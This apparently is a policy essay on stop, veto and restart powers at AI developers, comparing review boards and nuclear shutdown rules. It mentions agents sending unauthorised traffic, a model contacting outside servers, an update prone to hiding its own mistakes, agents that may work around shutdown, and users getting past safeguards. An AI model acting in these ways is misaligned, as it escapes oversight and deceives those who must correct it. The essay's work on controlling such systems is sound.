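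Competition adds to the pressure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of commercial pressure. Financial commitments have since grown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs new models to sell.

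If a chief executive leans towards approval for these reasons, a rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike will let too many dangerous projects through. Requiring a second person's agreement is one way to counter that tendency. Mowshowitz's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had advised against launching but had no veto, and those deciding were under political pressure.

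The example also shows that it matters who holds the veto. The engineers might have used one, but giving it to their managers would have achieved nothing, because the managers overruled the engineers' advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. A safety officer who also leads the company's research, or whose wealth is mostly in its shares, would not be fully independent in this sense.

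### Too little time to persuade a superior

A veto is useful before work begins. Once a model is running, the first person to notice a problem may be a junior engineer on a night shift. If only the chief executive can order a stop, the engineer has to convince a manager, who has to convince a director, and so on, while the model keeps running. Mowshowitz's red button is meant for this situation. It lets one person stop the work, and superiors can examine the evidence afterwards.

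*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies allocate the power to interrupt machines, begins with the simplest case, the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, without permission or expertise, because the hazard is obvious and delay is dangerous. But letting anyone stop a machine does not guarantee that someone will, or that they will do it well. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez also notes that someone who presses the button without cause can injure the people riding.

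It is harder to judge when to stop an AI system than when to stop an escalator. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A stop button would have helped in May only if an engineer had been willing to press it on weak evidence. Supporters of easy stops can fairly conclude that stopping should require little evidence, but the case also shows that somebody has to be looking for such signs.

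Perez offers broader evidence on what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. The study used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, the system was not stopped. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, Perez asked whether the authority to stop or the technical means was missing. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and AI agents. These incidents come from AI use in general, so they are only indirect evidence about training runs at large developers. Still, they suggest that giving a safety officer more authority would not be enough for agents unless the company also built a reliable way to halt them.

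The same study finds that US law does not assign anyone the power to halt AI agents, so an engineer who wants to stop one must rely mainly on the company's own rules.

### A working example from research on human subjects

American law already has an asymmetric rule in another field. Federal regulations on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46) require most of the studies they cover to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB). This committee includes at least one member mainly concerned with science, one mainly concerned with other matters, and one with no other connection to the institution. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could act as an IRB for safety and ethics more generally.

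Under Section 46.112, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a study that the board has approved may still face "further appropriate review and approval or disapproval by officials of the institution". But those officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by ...".

Under Section 46.113, the board also "shall have authority to suspend or terminate approval of research" already under way if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". It must give its reasons and promptly inform the researcher, the institution and the head of the relevant federal department or agency.

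An AI developer could copy the rule by putting a safety committee in the place of the review board and the chief executive in the place of the institution's officials.

| Research with human subjects | The same rule at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The board approves a study, and officials may still refuse it. | The committee approves a release, and the chief executive may still cancel it. |
| The board refuses a study, and officials cannot approve it. | The committee refuses a release, and the chief executive cannot go ahead. |
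| The board suspends an approved study after unexpected serious harm or a breach of its requirements. | The committee suspends a training run or withdraws a model on the same grounds. |

If the committee in the invented example had signed on Monday, the copied rule would not clearly allow it to suspend Thursday's release over Tuesday's test result, because nobody had been hurt and nobody had broken a requirement. A developer would need to add a third ground for suspension, such as serious new evidence of danger.

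Other parts of the regulation show how a company might keep such a rule workable. Researchers normally need the board's approval before they change a study, but they may act at once when a change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. In a similar emergency, an engineer could cut off a model's internet access without waiting for a committee. The board must also review many continuing studies at least once a year, so approval of those studies does not last indefinitely.

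For low-risk work, approving is easier than rejecting. A single experienced reviewer may approve certain kinds of study that involve no more than minimal risk, but only the full board may reject one. An AI developer could likewise let one committee member approve a routine model update but require a meeting to block it.

The comparison has limits. Under the regulation, boards must weigh the risks and benefits of the study itself, and not the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. An AI safety committee would spend much of its time on wide effects like these, such as whether criminals could misuse a model, which are harder to estimate and easier to dispute.

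The federal government also supports and oversees review boards. Federal agencies cannot fund research that fails to meet the requirements, and officials can check whether a board is competent. In one letter, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that the members attending a board's meetings lacked the expertise to review the research before them. A committee inside an AI company would have no such support or oversight unless a law or contract provided it.

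### When a delay cannot be undone either

One objection to this argument is that the effects of waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the damage it prevents. A developer cannot recover the weeks in which its rented computers stood idle. If a model would have sped up medical research, patients who died during a pause cannot benefit from its later release. A rival may also overtake the developer during the pause.

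If a safe model in the numerical example brings a benefit of 20 a month instead of 10, publishing at once is worth 20 over the two months and waiting is worth 16. The option value is still 6, but the company now gives up 10 in expected benefits for it. A stop is therefore justified only if the harm it avoids is large and likely enough to outweigh the benefits lost to the delay, even when publishing is irreversible and waiting is not.

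Supporters can reply that the losses from a delay usually build up week by week, and the company can limit them by ending the delay. The harm from a dangerous model whose weights have escaped may come all at once, and nobody may be able to contain it. This reply is persuasive for catastrophic risks but weaker for moderate ones, such as a somewhat higher rate of online fraud, where the benefits of an earlier release could well outweigh the harm.

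It can also be hard to decide when to stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses of the same length on the same path of development. What researchers learn from an early pause protects more of the path. But stronger models can make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from a later pause has less time to go out of date. The paper finds that pausing as early as possible is best if safety work is equally productive throughout and all its results carry over to later models. Otherwise a later pause can be better. A safety officer should therefore ask whether the company would learn more from a pause of the same length later, but this is no reason to deny the officer the power to stop.

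### Whether a committee would refuse too much

The other main objection is that the committee has its own incentive to refuse. Its members will have to explain themselves if a model they approved causes a disaster, but if they hold back a safe model, the people who lose out may never know. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar problem in judging people by results, since a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A rule meant to correct a bias towards approval could create a bias towards refusal, and nothing ensures that the two would cancel out.

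Research ethics committees face much the same incentives, and they rarely refuse a study outright. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* reports that 25 committees rejected 16 of the 1,143 study plans they recorded in 1994, or 1.4%. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* reports an average rejection rate of 4.5% in 2002 among the six committees with figures, none of which rejected more than 10%.

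These rates probably understate how much the committees prevent. Researchers may hold back plans they expect a committee to refuse, and in the French sample they withdrew 48 plans before approval, three times as many as the committees rejected. The French committees also approved only 31% of eligible plans without asking for changes. Some of those changes must have protected patients and others may have achieved little, but the figures don't show how many did either.

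Delay is the more visible drawback. The French committees took a median of 16 days to approve a plan without changes and 48 days when they wanted major ones. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers submitted two study plans to 34 boards. No board objected to either, yet the median time to a final vote was 38.5 days and the longest was 130. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found a wider spread for a brain injury study that only observed patients, with a median of 114 days to the approval needed to begin and a range of one to 535 days. All the boards reviewed the same study, so differences in risk between projects cannot explain the spread.

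The boards account for only part of the lost time. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found that boards at 14 American sites took an average of 14 days to approve a study, while the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it. The paper suggests that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have caused the late submissions. If so, a review rule can slow work before any committee sees it.

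Whether the delays do more harm than good is still in dispute. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries*, argues that ethics review causes more deaths than it prevents. The evidence includes a median of 216 days from a study's first planning call to approval by a central board, and 784 days from the first regulatory submission to opening a site for a stroke trial, although the second figure includes time spent with other regulators. Pearce was answering Min-Fu Tsan, who had written that no data showed that review delays trials, and that a 2018 reform had ended the duplication between boards. Pearce's argument about delay is stronger than Tsan's. But showing that review causes more deaths than it prevents requires an estimate of how many people the boards protected, which the delay figures don't provide.

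One of Pearce's examples should encourage supporters of a veto. A reform called "Real-Time IRB" cut review time by about 70%, from 63 days to 18.8, while the board kept its power to refuse. Frequent meetings seem to help. The fastest of the South African committees met every two weeks, although it also had more full-time members than the others.

An AI developer would need a committee at least that quick. A 114-day review would take longer than the three months that can pass between Anthropic's risk reports, and managers would soon look for ways around it. Under the federal regulation, a board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. This requirement protects against careless refusals and would add little time.

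## The case for leaving both decisions with the chief executive

A chief executive could accept that commercial pressure distorts approvals and still refuse to give a safety committee a veto. Under the alternative, the adviser-and-decider design used at OpenAI, the chief executive hears the safety staff's advice and then decides whether to proceed or stop. Most arguments for this design are about how organisations work, so they would also apply to a hospital or a shipping line.

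### One person to answer for the decision

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single decision-maker in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788), which defended having one American president instead of an executive council. Hamilton argued that when several people share a decision that goes wrong, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. An AI company's chief executive who decides alone cannot tell the board or a court that the safety officer also agreed. A chief executive who expects to take all the blame has a strong reason to read the test results carefully.

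Shared approval can also make both people less careful. The chief executive may assume that the officer has checked the details, while the officer may assume that the chief executive would not have proposed a release if there were serious doubts about it.

But a veto doesn't reduce the chief executive's responsibility for what goes ahead. If the officer and the chief executive must both approve a release, the chief executive will have approved every dangerous one. The officer's power matters only when a project does not go ahead, and then everyone knows who refused. The chief executive can fairly deny responsibility for a wrongful stop, which may annoy shareholders who want to know why a safe product was late, but the public has more to fear from wrongful approvals.

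GovAI's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy suggests that Anthropic could increase accountability, with relatively few drawbacks, by also requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Two signatories might still rely on each other, but a company could reduce that risk by having each write down their reasons before seeing the other's.

Accountability also has a limit, however many people sign. It relies on the threat of consequences for the decision-maker, and the worst a chief executive can expect is to lose their job, their fortune and perhaps their liberty. Those penalties are a serious deterrent against a defective product, but they are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

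### Weighing safety against everything else

Decisions about a model usually involve more than how dangerous it is. Suppose that in the invented Thursday case, the version customers already use has a security hole that the new model would fix. Suppose also that a hospital group has planned a service around the promised release date, and that the company's lawyers think they must tell a regulator about Tuesday's test result before any release. The chief executive hears from everyone involved, while the safety officer is an expert on only some of these issues.

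OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, describes looking at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses". These will sometimes conflict, and someone has to decide between them. An officer who can refuse on safety grounds alone may never have to weigh the other considerations.

Supporters of a veto can answer that this is the point of having one. A building inspector does not consider the landlord's lost rent when refusing to certify a staircase, and the landlord can still build any staircase that would pass. This is a good answer if the officer may refuse only because of severe risks, but not if the officer may refuse for any reason. A company that grants a veto should therefore write down the grounds for using it.

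Staff may also be more open with an adviser who has no veto than with an officer who has one. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy was that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because this would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. Individual engineers may likewise hold back information from an officer who could end their project that afternoon. An officer with a veto would therefore need direct access to test results, to avoid depending on what colleagues volunteer.

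### When going ahead is the safer choice

A veto protects people only if the status quo is safe, but sometimes the danger comes from a model already in use. Suppose customers find a way around a released model's safeguards and use the model to write attack code. Engineers produce an update that resists the trick, but early tests suggest the update is more likely to hide mistakes in its own work. The chief executive wants to release it tonight. If the officer must also approve and refuses, the older model stays in service with its safeguards broken.

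Such a deadlock becomes more likely as more people have to agree. Anthropic has not published a rule for resolving one, whereas OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisers.

The company needs some way to act quickly, but this need not be a general power to overrule the officer. An officer who can also order a stop can take the older model offline while the argument continues. Customers then lose a service instead of remaining exposed to attack. This could cause harm if hospitals depend on the model, and it would not work if the model's weights have been published.

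The company could also exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, such as blocking an account or switching off a feature. Federal rules on human research have a similar exception for changes that remove an immediate hazard. A replacement model would not qualify because it brings risks of its own. The chief executive might instead be allowed to release it for a week, after which the approval would lapse unless the officer agreed.

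### What a long stop does to safety research

Safety researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people effectively or act coherently as agents. Amodei compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

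A stop can cut researchers off from a company's most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September 2026, it paused testing as well as training. Testing is one of the main ways a company finds out whether a model is dangerous. Supporters of a single decision-maker could say that a chief executive, who oversees everything the company does, is best placed to avoid interrupting useful work.

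But a company can stop training a model without stopping research on it. When OpenAI paused frontier training in August, it also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Amodei argued in his September essay that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and that using this time for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

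The effect on research therefore depends on whether the order covers training the next model, running the current one, or both. This is a good reason to define stop orders narrowly, but it does little to show that only the chief executive should issue them, since a safety officer probably knows as well as anyone which experiments ought to continue. If a stop lasts very long and other developers carry on, however, the company's researchers will eventually be studying models well behind the frontier.

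### Making a halt harder to order than continuing

The hard-stop design goes further than leaving both decisions with one person, because the chief executive can approve a training run but only the board can halt it. The reasoning is that a long halt is a bigger decision than continuing. A company that suspends its main training run for three months leaves expensive computers idle, may break promises to customers and could lose staff to rivals. Companies usually take decisions of that size to their boards. Continuing an approved run only carries out a plan the company has already accepted. Requiring the board's agreement also prevents one nervous or mistaken person from halting a run.

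One weakness in this reasoning is that the company accepted the plan on the evidence it had at the time. People usually propose a halt because they have learned something new, so deciding to continue is a fresh decision too.

The design also conflicts with the accountability argument. A chief executive who was convinced a run was dangerous but could not persuade the board would have to keep it going, which would make it hard to hold the chief executive responsible for the result. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed it could build AI safely also assumes that someone could act on that belief.

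Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that makes halting harder than continuing. Anthropic's policy is closer to the opposite: some decisions to proceed need extra approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the best argument for making a long halt difficult comes from Anthropic's reasoning about competition.

### The argument against pausing alone

In the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. If one paused to put protections in place while others kept training and deploying models without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if they had carried on. Anthropic says this situation has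 not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals and that the rivals do not slow down as well. It also assumes that the pause lasts long enough for the company to lose its position, and that this position is useful for making AI safer.

Anthropic defends the last assumption with what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that a company can exert this pressure to some extent even when it is not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026)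 uses these concessions against Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company has less reason to race for first if it can improve others' practices from second place, and that by racing it encourages its rivals to race too.

Anthropic's competitor-dependent commitments follow the same reasoning, because the two promises to delay apply mainly when a delay would do the company little harm, either because it is clearly ahead or because its competitors are all well protected already. Under a third commitment, if a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Outside these cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

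According to GovAI, the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and adds protections if others do, or if it has a clear lead. So the earlier promise to pause was never unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

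GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the competition problem is real, and prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But it thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the dangers seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

Events in 2026 partly tested this case. In August, OpenAI unilaterally slowed work on its forthcoming Astra model, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. OpenAI paused again in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost."

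Its main rival, Anthropic, then slowed down as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, between November and January. Amodei cited faster progress in AI and OpenAI's security incident as his reasons, so OpenAI's pauses may not have caused the delay. Anthropic is also hardly the careless rival described in its own argument. Still, these events show that when one developer pauses, others may soon slow down too.

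### From a company's promises to its internal powers

Anthropic's argument is about what a company should promise the outside world, not who inside the company may order a stop. A promise to pause in certain circumstances commits the company whatever its rivals are doing, but a safety officer with the power to stop work can take rivals into account and decide against a stop. A company could therefore refuse to promise any pause and still let an officer order one.

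The argument does apply to a power to impose very long halts. If an officer could keep a training run suspended for a year against everyone else's wishes, the company might well lose its position in the way Anthropic describes. The officer might also know little about how close the company's competitors were. Someone with a wider view should decide whether a halt of that length continues, but this could be the board instead of the chief executive, who may know most about the competition but also feels the most pressure from it.

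The argument is very weak for stops of a few hours, because no rival will take over the frontier while an engineer spends an afternoon finding out why an agent has contacted an unfamiliar server. Vetoing a release also sets the company back less against its rivals than halting training does, because the company loses sales but can continue its research.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it can also tolerate delays of weeks. Besides delaying its next model, it has decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference may indicate how much longer Anthropic would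 wait if its competitors had to wait too.

### Common limits for every developer

If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would have to pause alone. OpenAI proposed such an arrangement in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers measure their progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and the model's score falls as it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually follow.

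Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the essay's logarithmic scale and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed standard. They might first need, for example, a successor to the current tools that check a model's written reasoning.

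Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin reports, they want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. They do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

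Even measuring how close a model is to the limit is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their score per piece, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to the limit than they are. Scoring per character should remove much of this distortion, and Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements.

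Getting every developer to agree is a harder problem, as The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* warns. Amodei's September essay adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI has asked for that support in *ai policy window*, which calls on governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the rules would bind OpenAI and its competitors and require alignment tests before deployment. GovAI likewise concludes that if no company can safely act alone, as Anthropic argues, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

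An enforced common limit would make every company stop at the same point, which would remove most of the competitive reason for making a halt there hard to order. It would also reverse the default, since a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards before continuing. It would help much less when only one company had a problem, such as a broken monitoring system, and its rivals were free to carry on. That company could still lose its competitive position during a long halt.

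Common measurements could be useful before anyone enforces a limit. Pachocki recognised that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood. If other developers also published their scores, Anthropic could judge more easily whether it had a clear lead, and so whether its promise to delay applied.

Stanciuc reports that Altman said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. This directly challenges Anthropic's commitments, but it is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to relax some safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

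Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for common rules, and then negotiating an international slowdown. The early pause is partly meant to show China that the pause is serious. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan uses the pause to obtain an agreement between countries, but a single company would have much less to bargain with.

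Even with common limits, someone at each company would have to judge, before a training run crossed a limit, whether the safeguards were good enough to present to outsiders. If the chief executive made that judgement alone, and no outsider could reject it, the commercial pressure to approve would be as strong as before.

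## The case for easy short stops and harder long ones

A company can let any engineer stop a training run for an hour and still leave a three-month halt to its board. On this intermediate view, the longer a stop lasts, the more senior its supporters must be. Cancelling a release, rather than holding it for a day, would also need a senior decision, as would restarting work that someone has stopped.

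Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this could work in the hypothetical government project, where any member of the technical staff could halt a run. That person might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing to two internal teams, one for compliance and one for risk estimation. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume the run or extend the halt, unless the matter had already been settled at a lower level. The president could also order a halt, but only through the project's designated contact, because the data centre would have no outside connection and therefore no remote off switch.

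This arrangement addresses the main reason for wanting an easy veto, the worry that a junior engineer will not persuade enough superiors in time. It also accepts much of the case for a single decision-maker. The engineer decides only that the work should wait while someone with wider responsibility looks at the evidence, and does not have to weigh a rival's progress against a hospital's needs.

A short stop takes little time from a training run. If nervous engineers stopped a run for an hour every week and were wrong every time, the company would lose 52 hours a year, or about 0.6% of the run's time, plus any work it had to repeat from the last saved copy. One justified stop could easily make up for that loss.

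In the hypothetical Thursday release, the safety officer could delay the model until Saturday, but could not delay it for the full two weeks without the board's approval. Two days might be enough to repeat the test on a more realistic network. The directors would also have four days to meet, twice as long as under the hard-stop design.

### Where short stops fall short

Stopping can be risky. Perez contrasts the escalator with the process plant, where shutting down too suddenly can cause the accident operators are trying to avoid, so they have to follow a sequence of steps. Taking a model offline while hospitals rely on it could do similar damage. Training runs and tests usually have no outside users, which makes them the best place for a stop power that anyone can use.

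Someone could also sabotage a project while pretending to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers limiting staff to requesting a halt, which a compliance team would review, but points out that even a quick review could come too late if a model slipped out of control within hours. Requiring senior approval only for halts longer than an hour keeps most of the speed and limits the damage a saboteur could do.

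An hour is useful only if a warning can reach someone senior in that time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The hardest cases are those where the evidence takes weeks to understand. If OpenAI's engineers had ordered a one-day stop over the unauthorised traffic they noticed in May 2026, the stop would probably have lapsed long before anyone understood the traffic. Whoever can extend a stop must therefore be willing to do so solely because nobody can yet explain what happened.

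### The power to restart

A power to stop work is worth far more if only the engineer who used it can restart the work than if the chief executive can do so five minutes later. Lawmakers have mostly left open who can restart work. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully explained when work could resume. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but does not specify the conditions for using them again.

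The Hastings-Woodhouse design has a smaller gap. A longer halt needs senior approval, and a restart needs a safety case that includes an emergency plan. If the senior people provide neither the approval nor the safety case, it is unclear whether the run should resume or stay off.

A developer also has to decide how much evidence a restart requires. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature review that found no solid framework for the conditions for resuming work. Most documents used the phrase "reduced to an acceptable level" to describe risk, without defining "acceptable". The closest proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping. This makes sense because a suspicion can justify a stop, but the developer should explain or fix its cause before restarting.

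A restart can also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI was moving its paused safety and alignment work to more secure systems ahead of other research. Putting safety work first partly addresses the objection that stops hold back safety research.

### Four restart rules

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that any workable arrangement needs identifiable people with defined authority to act. The table compares four ways of choosing who has that authority over a restart.

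| Restart rule | Who holds the real power | How people could abuse it | Record that would expose the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever stopped the work must agree | The person who ordered the stop | That person holds out for something unrelated, or a manager pressures them into agreeing | What the person wanted to know when they ordered the stop, and every later conversation about restarting |
| A superior may override | The superior | The superior restarts the work without reading the evidence | The time of the override, the evidence the superior had seen, and the reasons |
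| The stop expires unless renewed | Whoever can renew it, and anyone who can delay them | Managers withhold evidence until time runs out, or engineers order one stop after another | When the committee asked for each piece of evidence and when it arrived, and what was new at each further stop |
| An outside body must agree | The outside body | The body delays for political reasons, or the company sends it a partial account | The body's criteria, dates and reasons, and the company's full file |

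A stop has the most force when work can't resume without the engineer's agreement. But this leaves an expensive decision to someone who may be at the end of a night shift, and whose manager may control their next promotion. The company also needs a deputy in case the engineer falls ill or resigns. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in which a panel of three reviews an employee's objection to a technical decision, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. An AI company could let a similar panel give or refuse consent in the engineer's place.

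Stopping the work helps the engineer even if the chief executive can override the stop, because the chief executive then has to restart the work deliberately and take responsibility for doing so. If the engineer only gave a warning, the work would continue while the chief executive considered it, and ignoring it might leave no record. A minimum wait of a few hours before any override would give the engineer time to gather evidence.

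An expiring stop favours whoever wants to resume, because they can let it lapse by preventing a vote. To extend it, the engineer's side has to assemble a committee, give it evidence and obtain a decision before the deadline.

Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should decide alone when to try again. In June 2026, the US government made part of a similar decision for Anthropic, although that dispute was about misuse by customers. The Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages over the next 19 days, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards.

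The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Without published conditions for the restart, outsiders could not judge whether 19 days was too long or too short.

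### A reactor that exceeds a safety limit

American nuclear regulation is an example of an outside body controlling restarts under published rules. A reactor's safety limits are bounds on important measurements, such as coolant pressure, and protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material inside. These limits are part of the plant's operating licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*).

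If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, federal regulations require the plant to shut it down, and operation "must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission", meaning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (eCFR, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, 10 CFR 50.36, text current to 9 July 2026). The company must notify the Commission, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for the steps it took to prevent a repeat. For power reactors, it must keep these records for three years after it reports the event.

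The regulation requires the shutdown, so nobody at the plant has to argue for it first, but it does not specify who carries it out. At plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules, only licensed operators may work the controls, with limited exceptions. The power to shut down by hand therefore belongs to the operators in the control room. A worker elsewhere who notices a danger has to alert them, which is a narrower power than a Toyota worker has.

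The plant should rarely need to rely on the operators' judgement at this point, because Section 50.36 requires it to set its automatic protective devices to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. Stopping can also be dangerous, so the regulation does not require a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel to shut down after exceeding a limit if shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety.

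A milder rule covers less serious faults. Each reactor has "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum performance for its safety equipment. If a pump falls below its minimum, for example, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial step that the plant's specifications permit. Once the pump meets the condition again, this rule does not require the operator to ask the NRC for permission to restart.

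Some plants have a fixed timetable for such faults. One plant's specifications, published by the NRC, set a timetable for faults the document doesn't otherwise provide for. Unless the operators correct the fault, they have eight hours to bring the reactor to hot shutdown, where it is off but its coolant is still hot, and another 30 hours to bring it to cold shutdown. The permission to run expires, so the reactor ends up off if nobody corrects the fault. An expiring stop has the opposite default, since work resumes if nobody acts.

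### What an AI developer could copy

An AI company could separate the power to halt from the power to proceed without waiting for a new law. The people who run a model would have to stop it after a serious breach, and someone who does not report to the same managers would have to approve a restart. That person would first receive a written account of what caused the breach and why the repair should work. After lesser faults, the people running the model could restart it themselves once they had met a written condition.

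A nuclear plant's measured limits are harder to copy in AI development. In an example from NRC training material, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that becomes the plant's limit, and operators can check the pressure on an instrument. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, and two competent people can interpret the same test differently, as the safety officer and the chief executive did before the hypothetical release.

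The nearest equivalent in AI is an event that clearly did or did not happen, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed test environment. A company could publish a short list of such events and require outside agreement before restarting work after any of them. Staff would still need the power to stop work for other reasons, because a model can become dangerous without causing an event on the list.

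AI companies also have no regulator equivalent to the NRC, and Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before companies develop new models. A company could promise to wait for an independent evaluator's consent, but unless the promise were legally binding, the company could break it when waiting became expensive.

An AI system may also be harder to shut down. Its agents can be active in several places, so halting those in one place may leave others running, and a capable agent may work around attempts to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt research models within 35 seconds of a decision. Such a system makes short stops more practical, but someone still has to decide when the models may run again.

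### One stopped training run, hour by hour

Suppose a monitoring engineer stops a training run because the model has connected 43 times to servers outside its test environment. The stop lasts 24 hours unless the company's safety committee extends it.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | The engineer stops the run and writes that it should stay off until someone has explained every connection. |
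| Monday, 3 a.m. | The safety committee receives the engineer's report. It has until 2 a.m. on Tuesday to extend the stop. |
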